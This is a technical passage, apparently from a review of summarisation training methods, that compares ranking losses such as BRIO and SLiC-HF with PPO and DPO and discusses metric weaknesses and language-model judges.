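If the scorer mistakenly puts D first, the order becomes D, A, B, C, and the pushes become +3 for D, +1 for A and −2 each for B and C. These pushes are the same whether D's score is 0.91 or 3.0, but RLOO's advantage for D would be 0.21 in the first case and 2.3 in the second. With a score of 3.0 for D, RLOO would also lower A's probability, because the average of the other three scores would rise to 1.4, above A's score.

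A ranking loss limits the harm from one wildly wrong score, though a small error can still swap the order of two candidates with nearly equal scores. It doesn't help much when the scorer makes the same mistake on every article. If the scorer always gives higher scores to summaries with copied sentences, those summaries will rank near the top of every list, and the model will learn to copy.

*BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025) tests a margin proportional to the difference in score instead of the distance in rank, and this gave the paper's best results on both CNN/DailyMail and XSum. In the example, multiplying score differences by 0.5 gives the same margins as before. But if D wrongly gets 3.0, the model has to raise D until it leads A by 1.05 instead of 0.1, so a large error again does more harm. This risk is small with ROUGE, which can't exceed 1, but would be bigger with a reward model whose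 scores have no upper limit.

### Why the ranking term can't work alone

As with DPO, the loss depends only on differences, so all the candidates can lose probability to other text. Subtracting 5 from all four values of f in the example leaves the loss at 0.7, but if f is the average log-probability per token, it makes every 60-token candidate about 10¹³⁰ times less probable. The candidates are all reasonably fluent because BART generated them, so training includes no comparisons that rank gibberish below a fluent summary.

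A second problem is that the loss compares whole summaries, so the model can create the required gap at a few tokens while its predictions elsewhere get worse. This does little harm if the model only ranks finished summaries, but it matters more when the model writes them, because writing requires sensible probabilities for the next token at every step.

Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the ranking term alone could no longer generate summaries. It could still choose among BART's candidates, and its choices had a ROUGE-1 score of 47.28, higher than those of SimCLS. The imitation loss restores the ability to generate summaries by raising the probability of each reference token, which lowers the probability of the other tokens at that position.

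DPO-trained models such as SummLlama3 still write well, so a loss that depends only on differences doesn't always ruin a summariser. How much training changes the model presumably matters too.

The table shows ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail for different values of γ, the weight on the ranking term.

| γ | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (BART) | 44.29 |
| 0.1 | 45.08 |
| 1 | 46.01 |
| 10 | 47.22 |
| 100 | 47.78 |
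| 1,000 | 46.83 |
| Ranking term only, choosing from BART's candidates | 47.28 |

The imitation loss still matters even though the ranking loss has a weight of 100. Because α is 2 on this dataset, f for a typical summary is only about −0.01, so the ranking terms are tiny before the weight multiplies them.

### What BRIO achieved

BRIO's ROUGE-1 score of 47.78 was a record for CNN/DailyMail in 2022. On XSum, starting from PEGASUS, it raised ROUGE-1 from 47.46 to 49.07. Prompted language models have since replaced summarisers of this kind for most purposes, so these scores are now mainly of historical interest, but some of the supporting tests still help explain the loss.

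One experiment varied the width of the beam search. With BART, widening the beam from 4 partial summaries to 100 lowered ROUGE-1 from 44.29 to 42.79, because the wider search found summaries that had higher probability under BART but were worse. With BRIO, the same change raised ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.23. This is good evidence that the ranking loss trained the model to assign higher probability to better summaries, as intended, at least when quality is measured by ROUGE.

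The improvement in ordering was still modest. Liu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each model's probabilities and the ROUGE scores of 16 candidates that the model had written, and found 0.047 for BART and 0.184 for BRIO. When both models scored the same candidates, written by PEGASUS, the correlation was 0.121 for BART and 0.277 for BRIO. The 79.6% at the start of this section comes from an easier test, with the best and worst candidates about 20 ROUGE points apart, and BRIO is much less reliable on candidates of similar quality.

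The ranking loss also stopped the model from writing "click here", a phrase left over from links on the news sites that appears in about 3% of the reference summaries in the test set. BART had learned to imitate the phrase and wrote it in 96 summaries. BRIO wrote it in none, probably because candidates containing it rarely scored well. Imitation training can't easily teach a model to leave the phrase out, because it provides no examples of what to avoid.

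Starting from BART and using only 100 articles, Liu and colleagues achieved more than 40% of the full improvement, reaching a ROUGE score of 45.81. Using fewer articles greatly reduces the number of summaries to generate, since the full dataset has about 287,000 training articles, and 16 candidates for each makes 4.6 million summaries. OpenAI's main PPO runs sampled a million, so a ranking loss doesn't by itself reduce the number of summaries a trainer has to generate. BRIO's model was far smaller than OpenAI's, though, and one pass over the data took about 20 hours on four consumer graphics cards.

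Liu and colleagues describe their method as more stable than reinforcement learning and less sensitive to design choices. The table of γ values gives some support to the claim about sensitivity, since every weight from 0.1 to 1,000 beat BART. However, they did not train BART on ROUGE with a policy gradient, so the experiment does not compare the two approaches directly. The closest comparison is with GOLD, an offline reinforcement learning method that learns from the reference summaries and whose best score was 45.40.

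BRIO's summaries stayed readable, unlike those of the network that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE alone in 2017. The ranking loss may not be the reason, because BRIO kept the imitation loss, which had fixed the problem in 2017. BRIO also started from a much better model and learned only from candidates that this model had written.

### Fresh candidates

Liu and colleagues tried a second round of training to replace BART's outdated candidates. The trained model generated new candidates and was then trained on them. ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.01, a small gain given that it required generating another full set.

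In *Momentum Calibration for Text Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) kept BRIO's ranking loss and its 100-to-1 weighting against imitation, but changed which model wrote the candidates. On CNN/DailyMail, their reimplementation of BRIO, with fixed candidates, scored 48.31. Generating candidates from the newest version of the summariser after every update scored 48.30. The best result, 48.88, came from a separate generator whose weights moved 0.5% of the way towards the summariser's at each step.

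The model usually stopped improving within one pass over the data when the candidates were fixed. The training loss stayed high with fully fresh candidates, and Zhang and colleagues cite instability as a reason for slowing the generator down. This doesn't fit well with the claim that ranking losses are stable and reinforcement learning isn't. Some of the stability seems to come from training on a fixed set of summaries, which PPO and RLOO don't do.

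### Does a gain on BERTScore rule out exploitation?

BRIO is trained on candidates ranked by ROUGE and then scores higher on ROUGE, so it may have learned to exploit the metric. Liu and colleagues tested this by training a second version on candidates ranked by BERTScore.

| Candidates ranked by | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking (BART) | 44.29 | 27.38 |
| ROUGE | 47.78 | 32.11 |
| BERTScore | 47.53 | 32.59 |

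Each version improved on both metrics. BRIO infers from this that the gains don't come from exploiting weaknesses of individual metrics. Liu and Liu had made a similar argument for SimCLS.

The inference holds for weaknesses that only one of the metrics has. For instance, if BRIO had learned to match exact words at the expense of meaning, BERTScore should have improved much less. But both metrics compare the summary with the same reference, so a summary that repeats the reference's important omissions or false statements scores higher on both. The table fits this explanation equally well. Training on either metric gave more than 90% of the gain from training on the other, as one would expect if the two measure nearly the same thing.

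*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) compared automatic metrics with human ratings of faithfulness, coherence and relevance on CNN/DailyMail and XSum. ROUGE-L and BERTScore had similar correlations with the human ratings, differing by no more than 0.04 for any of the three qualities on either dataset. Both metrics correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum.

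A better test is to change what human raters compare the summary with. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), which has the same first author as *BRIO*, did this with 100 CNN/DailyMail articles and ratings from 1 to 5. In the last row, raters checked which facts from the reference appeared in the summary.

| What raters compared the summary with | BART | BRIO |
|---|---|---|
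| The reference | 2.93 | 3.07 |
| The article | 3.52 | 3.49 |
| Nothing (summary shown alone) | 3.58 | 3.51 |
| Facts from the reference | 36.7% | 42.9% |

Raters scored BRIO higher than BART when they judged summaries against the reference, but about the same when they judged them against the article. Across 12 summarisers, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore correlated strongly with the reference-based ratings (0.84 and 0.78). Their correlations with the article-based ratings were −0.21 and −0.18, which are hard to distinguish from zero with 12 systems.

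Across the same 12 systems, the article-based ratings correlated at 0.93 with ratings from people who hadn't seen the article, and at 0.88 with summary length. Some raters may therefore have been rewarding longer summaries that read well, so the result doesn't prove that BRIO's summaries are no better than BART's.

The last row shows that BRIO's summaries contained more of the reference's facts, so its improvement wasn't only in wording. The summaries weren't longer either, averaging 69.6 words on the full test set compared with 71.0 for BART. BRIO had become better at predicting the reference's content, but whether that makes a better summary depends on the reference.

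The references in these datasets are not very good. On CNN/DailyMail they are the bullet points published with the article on the website, and on XSum they are the article's own introduction, which the dataset's makers removed from the text. Either can contain facts that the rest of the article doesn't mention. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang and colleagues had three crowd workers rate each summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the references averaged 3.94 out of 5 for relevance and 3.20 for coherence. BRIO got 4.40 and 3.94, and PEGASUS, trained only by imitation, got 4.38 and 3.93. BRIO's ratings were therefore almost the same as PEGASUS's, although its ROUGE score was more than three points higher.

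ROUGE and BERTScore can also both give higher scores to the summaries people like less. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found that BRIO beat a prompted GPT-3 model on both metrics, with ROUGE-1 at 38.5 against 31.9 for CNN articles. But when people compared summaries of 100 recent CNN articles, the majority chose GPT-3's as the best for 58% of the articles and BRIO's for 36%. GPT-3 was never trained to imitate the reference summaries, so metrics based on them put it at a disadvantage, whether they count matching words or compare embeddings.

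The evidence on whether BRIO picked up the references' errors is mixed. Lee and colleagues scored CNN/DailyMail summaries with QAFactEval, which generates questions from a summary and checks the answers against the article. On a scale up to 5, BART scored 4.55, BRIO 4.07 and the references 3.46. This suggests BRIO moved towards the references' level of accuracy, but QAFactEval tends to give higher scores to summaries that copy from the article, and BRIO copies less. About 24% of the word pairs in its summaries don't appear in the article, compared with 9% for BART. GPT-4 rated the two about equally consistent with the article, at 4.45 for BRIO and 4.42 for BART.

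Their more useful experiment kept the loss but changed how candidates were ranked. They scored each candidate by its average ROUGE overlap with the other candidates, on the theory that true details recur across candidates while invented ones vary. With all other settings the same, ranking by this score instead of by ROUGE against the reference lowered ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 47.21 to 46.03. QAFactEval rose from 4.21 to 4.42, and GPT-4's consistency rating from 4.52 to 4.58. The differences are small and there were no human ratings, but they suggest that ranking against the reference had made the model's summaries somewhat less accurate.

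Better references would remove part of the problem. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* links the metrics' weak agreement with human judgments to poor references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) found that the metrics agreed better with human ratings when summaries written by language models replaced the original references.

Even so, ROUGE may not be able to rank candidates that are all good. In *SCURank*, Wang, Lin and Kao (2026) used BRIO's loss to train a small summariser on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, with candidates from nine large language models. They scored its output against summaries by freelance writers instead of the original bullet points. Imitation alone gave a ROUGE-1 score of 43.8. Adding a ranking by ROUGE gave 43.2 and adding one by BERTScore gave 43.9, and both differences from imitation alone are within the variation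 between runs. When the candidates all came from one model and varied less, ranking by ROUGE raised the score from 42.3 to 43.3.

Ranking by ROUGE also produced the most copying of the five rankings Wang and colleagues compared. On a measure of the length of copied passages, its summaries scored 16.3, against 10.0 with BERTScore and 2.7 for the language models' own summaries. Wang and colleagues did best with a ranking based on how many candidates share each fact, which gave a ROUGE-1 score of 44.8 and a copying score of 6.7. Liu and colleagues' 2026 system for controlling summaries likewise keeps the margin ranking loss but replaces ROUGE, using scores from a model instead.

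## SLiC-HF: a pairwise ranking loss set against PPO

A ranking loss works with any scorer that can order summaries, so human preferences can replace ROUGE. In 2023, researchers at Google tried this with a method called SLiC-HF, using the Reddit posts and human comparisons that OpenAI had used for PPO. They also asked people to compare SLiC-HF's summaries with OpenAI's. Few other studies have compared a ranking loss with PPO on summaries.

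### Four losses on the same candidates

*Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues, 2022) introduced sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as an extra stage after imitation training. The model first generates several candidate summaries for each training document. Training then continues with a loss that makes the candidates most similar to the reference summary more probable than the others.

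The paper compares four losses, keeping the other settings the same. The table gives each loss's gain in average ROUGE over the imitation-trained model, across four summarisation datasets.

| Loss | Gain |
|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking with a fixed margin | 4.27% |
| Pairwise ranking, margin proportional to the difference in score | 3.63% |
| Listwise ranking, as in BRIO | 3.49% |
| Expected score | 3.47% |

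The expected-score loss is the closest of the four to reinforcement learning. It rescales the candidates' probabilities so that they sum to 1, then maximises the average score under those probabilities. The average covers the whole list, so it has no sampling noise once the candidates are fixed. This loss scored only about a quarter of a ROUGE point below the best ranking loss, even though each ranking loss had a margin to tune and it had none. Such a small difference is weak evidence for Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the order of the candidates matters more than their exact scores.

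### The hinge loss and its anchor

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, kept the pairwise loss with a fixed margin and used human preferences to decide which summary is better:

L = max(0, δ − log p(Y₊ | X) + log p(Y₋ | X)) − λ · log p(Y_ref | X)

The first term is a hinge loss with margin δ, which is set to 1. If the preferred summary Y₊ has a log-probability of −30 and the rejected summary Y₋ has −28, the term is 3, and training raises the first log-probability and lowers the second. The gradient with respect to each log-probability stays constant in size until Y₊ leads by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as Y₋, and then drops to zero. DPO's gradient shrinks gradually and never reaches zero.

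The second term is the ordinary imitation loss, weighted by λ. Like the KL penalty in PPO, it keeps the model close to sensible text, but it doesn't need a frozen copy of the starting model. The text to imitate can be the reference summary or the best of the model's own candidates. The two worked about equally well, so the method doesn't need human-written references at this stage.

The anchor may have little effect. In the 2022 experiments, about 85% of the gain remained without one. In a follow-up by most of the same researchers, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), varying the anchor weight from 0 to 500 on the Reddit posts changed the win rate by only half a point.

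This seems to contradict BRIO, which could no longer generate summaries after training on the ranking term alone. The margins may explain the difference. On 60-token news summaries, BRIO's loss requires the best of 16 candidates to lead the worst by about 54 in log-probability. The margin is 1 in SLiC-HF and 20 in the follow-up, so the model can satisfy the loss with a much smaller change.

### The model's own candidates or existing pairs

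SLiC-HF has two versions. In the first, the imitation-trained model writes eight summaries of each post, and a scorer trained on OpenAI's human comparisons ranks them. The second trains directly on the human comparisons, so it needs no scorer or new summaries, but most of the summaries in those comparisons come from other models.

Zhao and colleagues built two scorers from T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter language model. The reward model takes a single summary and outputs the probability that it is good, while the ranking model takes two summaries and selects the better one. The ranking model matched human judgments on 73.2% of held-out comparisons, and the reward model on 71.3%.

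The ranking model orders the candidates by a knockout tournament. With four candidates, it compares the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then compares the two winners. Eight candidates need seven comparisons, and each comparison gives one training pair.

The summariser was T5-Large, with 770 million parameters. In this table, the win rate is the share of its summaries that the ranking model ranked above the original posters' summaries, which averaged 27 words.

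| Training | Words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the posters' summaries | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further imitation of summaries people preferred | 31.2 | 51.7% |
| Further imitation of the best of 8 candidates | 28.3 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on existing human pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on its own candidates, reward model | 38.4 | 82.4% |
| SLiC-HF on its own candidates, ranking model | 38.0 | 86.2% |

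The method in the last row has an advantage, because the same ranking model ordered its training candidates and judged the results. But human raters confirmed the larger differences. They compared four summaries of each of 100 posts and chose SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the post author's 13%, and the imitation-trained model's and the best-of-8 imitation model's 5% each. As with DPO on FeedSum, training on both better and worse summaries helped much more than imitating the best.

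The case for training a model on its own candidates is less clear. In the follow-up, which used DPO's loss, an automatic judge slightly favoured the model trained on its own samples over the one trained on human pairs. But when human raters compared three systems, they chose the model trained on human pairs 21% of the time and the one trained on its own samples 10% of the time. They chose the third system, whose samples were selected more carefully, 48% of the time.

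### The comparison with OpenAI's PPO model

Zhao and colleagues didn't run PPO themselves because they considered it hard to implement and tune correctly. Instead, they had crowd workers compare their model's summaries with those OpenAI had published in 2020. "Preferred" is the share of comparisons each side won, with Google's model listed first.

| Google's 770M model | OpenAI's 6.7B model | Preferred | Rating out of 5 | Words |
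|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Imitation only | 56–44 | 3.59 v 3.48 | 23.7 v 24.6 |
| SLiC-HF, reward model | PPO | 56–44 | 3.78 v 3.70 | 38.4 v 33.0 |
| SLiC-HF, ranking model | PPO | 66–34 | 3.85 v 3.61 | 36.9 v 33.0 |

Only the last result is statistically significant. The 66–34 win is weak evidence that the ranking loss is better than PPO, even though the winning model is about a ninth of the size.

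Before either model had learned from human preferences, raters already preferred Google's to OpenAI's 56–44. That difference could be chance, but SLiC-HF with a reward model then beat PPO by exactly the same margin. On these figures, the two methods improved their starting models by about the same amount. The number of parameters is a poor guide to how well each model summarises, because Google's T5 reads the post with a separate encoder network, while OpenAI's model has no encoder.

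The scorers also differed. OpenAI's reward model had 6.7 billion parameters and scored one summary at a time, so the fairer comparison is with SLiC-HF using the 11-billion-parameter reward model, and that comparison had no significant winner. Zhao and colleagues argue that the ranking model's lead also counts in favour of ranking losses, because they can use a pairwise scorer directly, while reinforcement learning needs a number for each summary. This is a real advantage, but a ranking model could also supply a reward for PPO. In the follow-up, Liu and colleagues turned the same kind of model into a reward by comparing every summary with one fixed baseline summary.

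Length accounts for much of SLiC-HF's remaining advantage over PPO. SLiC-HF's summaries were four or five words longer than PPO's, and OpenAI's labellers had already shown a preference for longer summaries. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, SLiC-HF and PPO performed about equally well.

The SLiC-HF experiment shows that a simple ranking loss, trained on the same human comparisons as a well-funded PPO project, can produce summaries about as good. Finding out which algorithm is better would require training the same starting model with both, against the same scorer.

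### What the method saves

The case for SLiC-HF rests more on its lower use of computing resources. Zhao and colleagues compare it with OpenAI's PPO set-up as follows, where p is the number of parameters in the summariser.

| | PPO | SLiC-HF, own candidates | SLiC-HF, human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory during training | 4p | p | p |
| Weights updated at each step | 2p | p | p |
| Summaries generated | 1 million | 800,000 | None |
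| Generation and scoring in parallel | Within a batch | Across the whole training set | Not needed |

During training, PPO keeps four equally large networks in memory: the summariser, the scorer, a value network and a reference model. SLiC-HF keeps only the summariser, because it finishes using the scorer before training starts and has no value network or reference model.

SLiC-HF generates only slightly fewer summaries than PPO, though the table suggests a larger gap. Eight candidates for each of the roughly 117,000 training posts come to about 936,000, close to PPO's million. The main difference is timing, because PPO has to generate a batch of 512 summaries and update the policy before generating the next batch. SLiC-HF's candidates all come from one fixed model, so any number of machines can generate and score them at once, and they need to process each post only once for all eight candidates.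 A trainer can then reuse the scored candidates to try several margins or learning rates.

RLOO and GRPO have removed part of this advantage. They have no value network, so with a reference model and a reward model of the same size they hold 3p in memory, and they update only p at each step, as SLiC-HF does. If the scorer is ROUGE or runs on another machine, the total falls to 2p, and SLiC-HF saves only the memory for the reference model. RLOO and GRPO also generate several summaries of each post together, so they can share the work of reading it. But Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) classify both as online methods in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, and they still have to generate and score new summaries throughout training. Avoiding that work is the main saving SLiC-HF still offers.

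Training with a ranking loss still requires a scorer, and SLiC-HF's had 11 billion parameters, 14 times as many as its 770-million-parameter summariser. Zhao and colleagues found that smaller T5 scorers didn't train reliably. Anyone repeating the work therefore needs hardware that can train a model as large as the scorer, and on such hardware the memory saved on the summariser hardly matters.

Seven comparisons per post also require about 820,000 scorer calls, not far below PPO's million. The follow-up used 64 candidates and 67 calls per post, or nearly 8 million calls in total. Liu and colleagues report that generating and ranking still took less than 10% of the training time, because the ranking model outputs a single token and the calls run in parallel. A language-model judge that writes out its reasoning before scoring would need far more computation per call.

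### Longer summaries, and no gain from more candidates

SLiC-HF lengthened the summaries from an average of 23.6 words to 38. PPO also lengthened summaries in OpenAI's project, so replacing reinforcement learning with a ranking loss doesn't remove the incentive to write more.

The version trained on existing human pairs had a worse problem. Its loss fell as expected, but its summaries kept getting longer. The 41-word average in the earlier table comes from a checkpoint that the researchers chose with the ranking model, before the summaries grew too long. Summary length did stabilise when the model was trained on its own candidates. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the human pairs caused the problem because they contain summaries the model would be unlikely to write itself.

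The loss may also be partly responsible. Unlike BRIO's, it doesn't divide log-probabilities by length. If every token has a probability of 0.5, a 20-token summary's log-probability is therefore about 14 higher than a 40-token one's. When people prefer the shorter summary, this gap already far exceeds the margin, so the pair has no effect on training. When they prefer the longer one, the loss is nearly 15 and the pair has its full effect. The model could therefore learn to write longer summaries even if people chose the shorter one half the time. Paired summaries from many different models probably differ more in length than samples from a single model, which would make the effect stronger.

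This instability complicates the usual contrast between ranking losses and reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that SLiC-HF is more stable than PPO because it doesn't rely on a value network's estimates, but they didn't run PPO themselves to compare. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition under which a contrastive gradient has lower variance than one that uses a single sample at a time. Lower variance wouldn't stop summaries from getting longer, though, if the loss consistently favours longer ones.

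Generating 64 candidates instead of 8 raised the win rate measured by the ranking model only from 86.2% to 86.4%, while the summaries grew from 38.0 to 40.5 words. Enlarging the summariser to 11 billion parameters raised the win rate to 96.1%. The tournament may be why extra candidates add so little. Whether there are 8 candidates or 64, about half of its pairs come from the first round, which matches candidates at random.

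The follow-up suggests that extra candidates can help after all. With DPO's loss and a different judge, a tournament among 64 candidates gave a win rate of 71.1%, compared with 68.6% for 8. Liu and colleagues raised this slightly, to 71.9%, by generating 64 candidates and keeping 8. Their procedure is more likely to keep high-scoring candidates, so the ones it keeps approximate samples from the ideal policy in DPO's derivation.

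### The hinge with and without a reference model

The follow-up also compared SLiC-HF's hinge loss with DPO on the same T5-Large summariser, using the same ranking model and posts. It tested a third loss, a hinge loss that, like DPO, divides each summary's probability by the reference model's. The table gives win rates against the posters' summaries, first according to the ranking model and then according to PaLM 2, a general language model not used in training.

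| Loss and source of pairs | Ranking model | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, human pairs | 84.4% | 67.7% |
| Hinge without reference model, human pairs | 86.9% | 60.5% |
| Hinge with reference model, human pairs | 83.9% | 66.6% |
| DPO, own samples | 88.6% | 69.0% |
| Hinge without reference model, own samples | 90.2% | 67.3% |
| Hinge with reference model, own samples | 88.0% | 68.5% |

SLiC-HF's loss ranked first under the ranking model and last under PaLM 2, with both kinds of pairs. Liu and colleagues see this as a sign that the model was exploiting the scorer. The loss did much worse under PaLM 2 with human pairs, where the length problem also appeared. Adding the reference model removes the initial advantage of shorter summaries, since every pair starts with a gap of zero, and it brought the hinge loss within about a point of DPO. SLiC-HF saves memory by dropping the reference model,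 but it also loses these benefits.

Many later papers use the name SLiC for the version with a reference model, so their results don't necessarily apply to SLiC-HF. Calandriello and colleagues define SLiC this way, and *AMaPO* (2025) describes it as a hinge variant of DPO. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place DPO and SLiC in one family of losses, with a logistic curve for DPO and a hinge for SLiC. They compared several losses from this family on summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge, and found that peak performance was similar and that the choice of β mattered more than the shape of the curve.

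### DPO as a ranking loss with a variable margin

The connection is closer than a family resemblance. Write D(p) for the gap in the trained model's log-probabilities, log p(Y₊ | X) − log p(Y₋ | X), and D(q) for the same gap in the reference model. The DPO loss is then

L = −log σ( β · [D(p) − D(q)] )

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, prove that as β grows, L/β approaches

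max(0, D(q) − D(p))

This is a hinge loss with D(q) as its margin. SLiC-HF requires the preferred summary to lead by 1 in every pair, whereas DPO's target is the gap the reference model already had. In practice β is often about 0.1, which is far from the limit, but L/β never exceeds the hinge by more than (log 2)/β, or 6.9 at that value. This is small compared with the gaps Yang and colleagues measured between pairs of chat answers, which had a standard deviation of 47.

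The margin is negative if the reference model gives the rejected summary the higher probability. Suppose D(q) is −10 and training raises D(p) to −4. The limiting loss is zero, although the trained model still gives the worse summary 55 times the probability of the better one. SLiC-HF's hinge loss would still be 5. With β at 0.1, DPO continues to push D(p) up, but its gradient shrinks as D(p) rises. If D(p) starts at −47, the gradient with respect to D(p) falls from half its maximum to less than 1% of it by the time the two summaries are equally probable.

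Negative margins are common. Yang and colleagues found that even the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective would favour the rejected answer in 45.5% of their chat pairs. That figure depends on the scale of the rewards. The average difference in reward was only 0.02, which on the Bradley–Terry scale would mean that people prefer the better answer 50.5% of the time, so the rewards were probably not on that scale. Because the differences were so small, the figure mostly reflects how often the reference model ranked the two answers wrongly. Summarisers can rank equally badly, as BART did before BRIO's training. This matters most with beam search, which can return the worse summary if DPO leaves the order unchanged.

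Yang and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that DPO and the KL-penalised objective are equivalent only if the ideal policy orders every pair correctly. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula and each pair has enough of them, both objectives have the same best gap, whether it is positive or negative. The objectives differ because a pair usually has just one label, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens. This also happens when the margin is positive.

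Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a positive amount to each of DPO's margins. On AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, CPO's length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 15.1% for SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF's margin is always positive, so a positive margin isn't enough to make a good loss. CPO helped far more when they deliberately spoiled the reference model by training it on rejected answers. In the mildest case, CPO scored 27.6% and DPO 17.2%. They didn't test summarisation, but the result suggests that DPO needs a reference model that already ranks summaries reasonably well.

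## Ranking by language-model judges, and what human readers found

SLiC-HF's ranking model was trained on tens of thousands of human comparisons. A general language model needs only a prompt to rank summaries, so it takes far less work to set up. In *On Learning to Summarize with Large Language Models as References*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) used such rankings to train a small summariser with BRIO's ranking loss. They also had people compare the summaries, so we can check the language models' judgements.

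The summariser was BART, with about 350 million parameters and already trained on CNN/DailyMail. Further training had three stages:

1. BART learned to imitate about 10,000 summaries by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.
2. It learned to imitate summaries by whichever language model served as the reference, such as GPT-4.
3. It wrote eight candidate summaries of each article, a scorer ranked them, and BART trained on the ranking loss and the imitation loss together.

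The margins were much smaller than BRIO's. For a summary of average length, the best candidate had to be twice as probable as the second and 14 times as probable as the eighth.

### GPTScore and GPTRank

Liu and colleagues tried two scorers. GPTScore, an existing method, is the length-normalised log-probability that the reference model gives to a candidate after reading the article and a request for a three-sentence summary:

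GPTScore(Y) = log p_ref(Y | X, prompt) / |Y|

This score measures how likely the reference model would have been to write a summary itself. Calculating it requires token probabilities, which OpenAI provided for an older model, text-davinci-003. That model's own summaries scored −0.271, which corresponds to a geometric average token probability of 76%. BART scored −0.420 after training to imitate them and −0.318 after ranking training on only 100 articles.

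GPT-3.5's summaries scored −0.498, lower than those of either of these small models. That is weak evidence that GPT-3.5's summaries were worse, because GPTScore mostly measures resemblance to text-davinci-003, and a BART model trained to copy that model naturally scores well.

GPTRank, which Liu and colleagues introduced, instead uses a prompt to have the reference model rank the summaries. The prompt contains the article and the numbered candidates, and the model writes an explanation followed by an order such as "4, 2, 7, 3, 5, 6, 8, 1". The researchers chose ranking because language models often give several summaries the same rating. To get candidates that differed enough to rank, they generated 32 with BART and kept eight that were unlike one another. For testing, they used a version of the prompt with two summaries and the option of a tie.

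### Imitation and ranking on the same budget

Ranking training comes after imitation, so any improvement might come from longer training alone. Liu and colleagues therefore compared each ranking-trained model with one trained to imitate more summaries, at a similar cost. With text-davinci-003, the comparison used about 2,000 summaries for imitation, while the ranking stage used 100 articles for training and 100 for validation. Each experiment cost $20 to $40 in OpenAI fees.

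With GPT-3.5 as the judge, ranking looked like the better use of the money. A BART model trained to imitate GPT-3.5 lost to it by 63 to 36, while one trained on GPT-3.5's rankings beat it by 51 to 49. With GPT-4 as the reference model, imitation lost by 56 to 43 and ranking won by 57 to 42. Neither win is statistically significant on 100 articles, but even a draw would be impressive for a model as small as BART.

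Crowd workers also compared three of these models with GPT-3.5 on 100 articles each. This table shows how often each BART model beat GPT-3.5, excluding ties.

| BART model | GPT-3.5 as judge | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Original training only | 11% | 14% |
| Imitating GPT-4 | 43% | 39% |
| Trained on GPT-4's rankings | 58% | 39% |

The judge and the crowd nearly agree on the first two models, but they are 19 points apart on the third, where the crowd preferred GPT-3.5 by 61 to 39. The gap opens only after training on a language model's rankings, as one would expect if BART had learned to write in ways that language models score highly but people don't care about. However, the samples are small. The 19-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, and the increase in the gap from the second row to the third could be due to chance.

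Self-preference can't explain the judge's verdict. GPT-3.5 was comparing the BART models' summaries with its own, so a bias towards its own writing would have made the BART summaries look worse.

### What the experts preferred

The crowd workers agreed with one another barely more than chance, so the co-authors themselves compared summaries of 50 articles, in shuffled order. They added to the comparison two BART models trained with Llama-2 as the reference. A tie counts for both sides.

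| Comparison | Overall preference |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 v original BART | 49–2 |
| GPT-3.5 v imitation of GPT-4 | 35–18 |
| Ranking v imitation, GPT-4 as reference | 39–17 |
| GPT-3.5 v imitation of Llama-2 | 38–18 |
| GPT-3.5 v ranking, Llama-2 as reference | 28–25 |
| Ranking v imitation, Llama-2 as reference | 31–22 |

The third row is the best evidence that ranking by a language model improves summaries. Excluding six ties, the ranking-trained model won 33 comparisons and lost 11, a result that would happen by chance less than once in 500 tries. The two models' summaries averaged 93 and 92 tokens, so length doesn't explain the difference. ROUGE alone would not have shown the improvement, because ROUGE-1 measured against GPT-4's own summaries fell from 63.2 to 58.7 with ranking training.

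The crowd workers' results don't show this improvement, since both models did about equally well against GPT-3.5. But comparing each model with a third system is less sensitive than comparing the two directly, and the crowd's figures are compatible with a gain of about 10 points. The direct comparison deserves more weight, though the experts were testing their own method.

Liu and colleagues highlight the fifth row because GPT-4 as a judge had preferred this Llama-2 version to GPT-3.5. The row is only weak evidence that GPT-4 was wrong, since the experts split 25 to 22, excluding ties. The model was also trained on candidates ranked by A3CU, not by GPT-4. A3CU estimates how much content a summary shares with a reference, in this case Llama-2's summary. If GPT-4 did overrate the model, the cause was therefore an ordinary judging error, not training against GPT-4.

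The results suggest that training on GPT-4's rankings improved BART's summaries, and that GPT-3.5's judgements overstated the improvement. Over-optimisation is a stronger claim, because it means that quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. Testing for it would require human ratings at several points in a longer run, but Liu and colleagues compared the models only before and after ranking training.

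Summary length was the one warning sign. With FLAN-T5 in place of BART, ranking training lengthened the summaries from 94 tokens to 108, and adjusting the length setting in beam search didn't remove the difference. Longer summaries also tended to rank higher under GPTRank, with a modest correlation of 0.24.

### How far the scorers agreed with the experts

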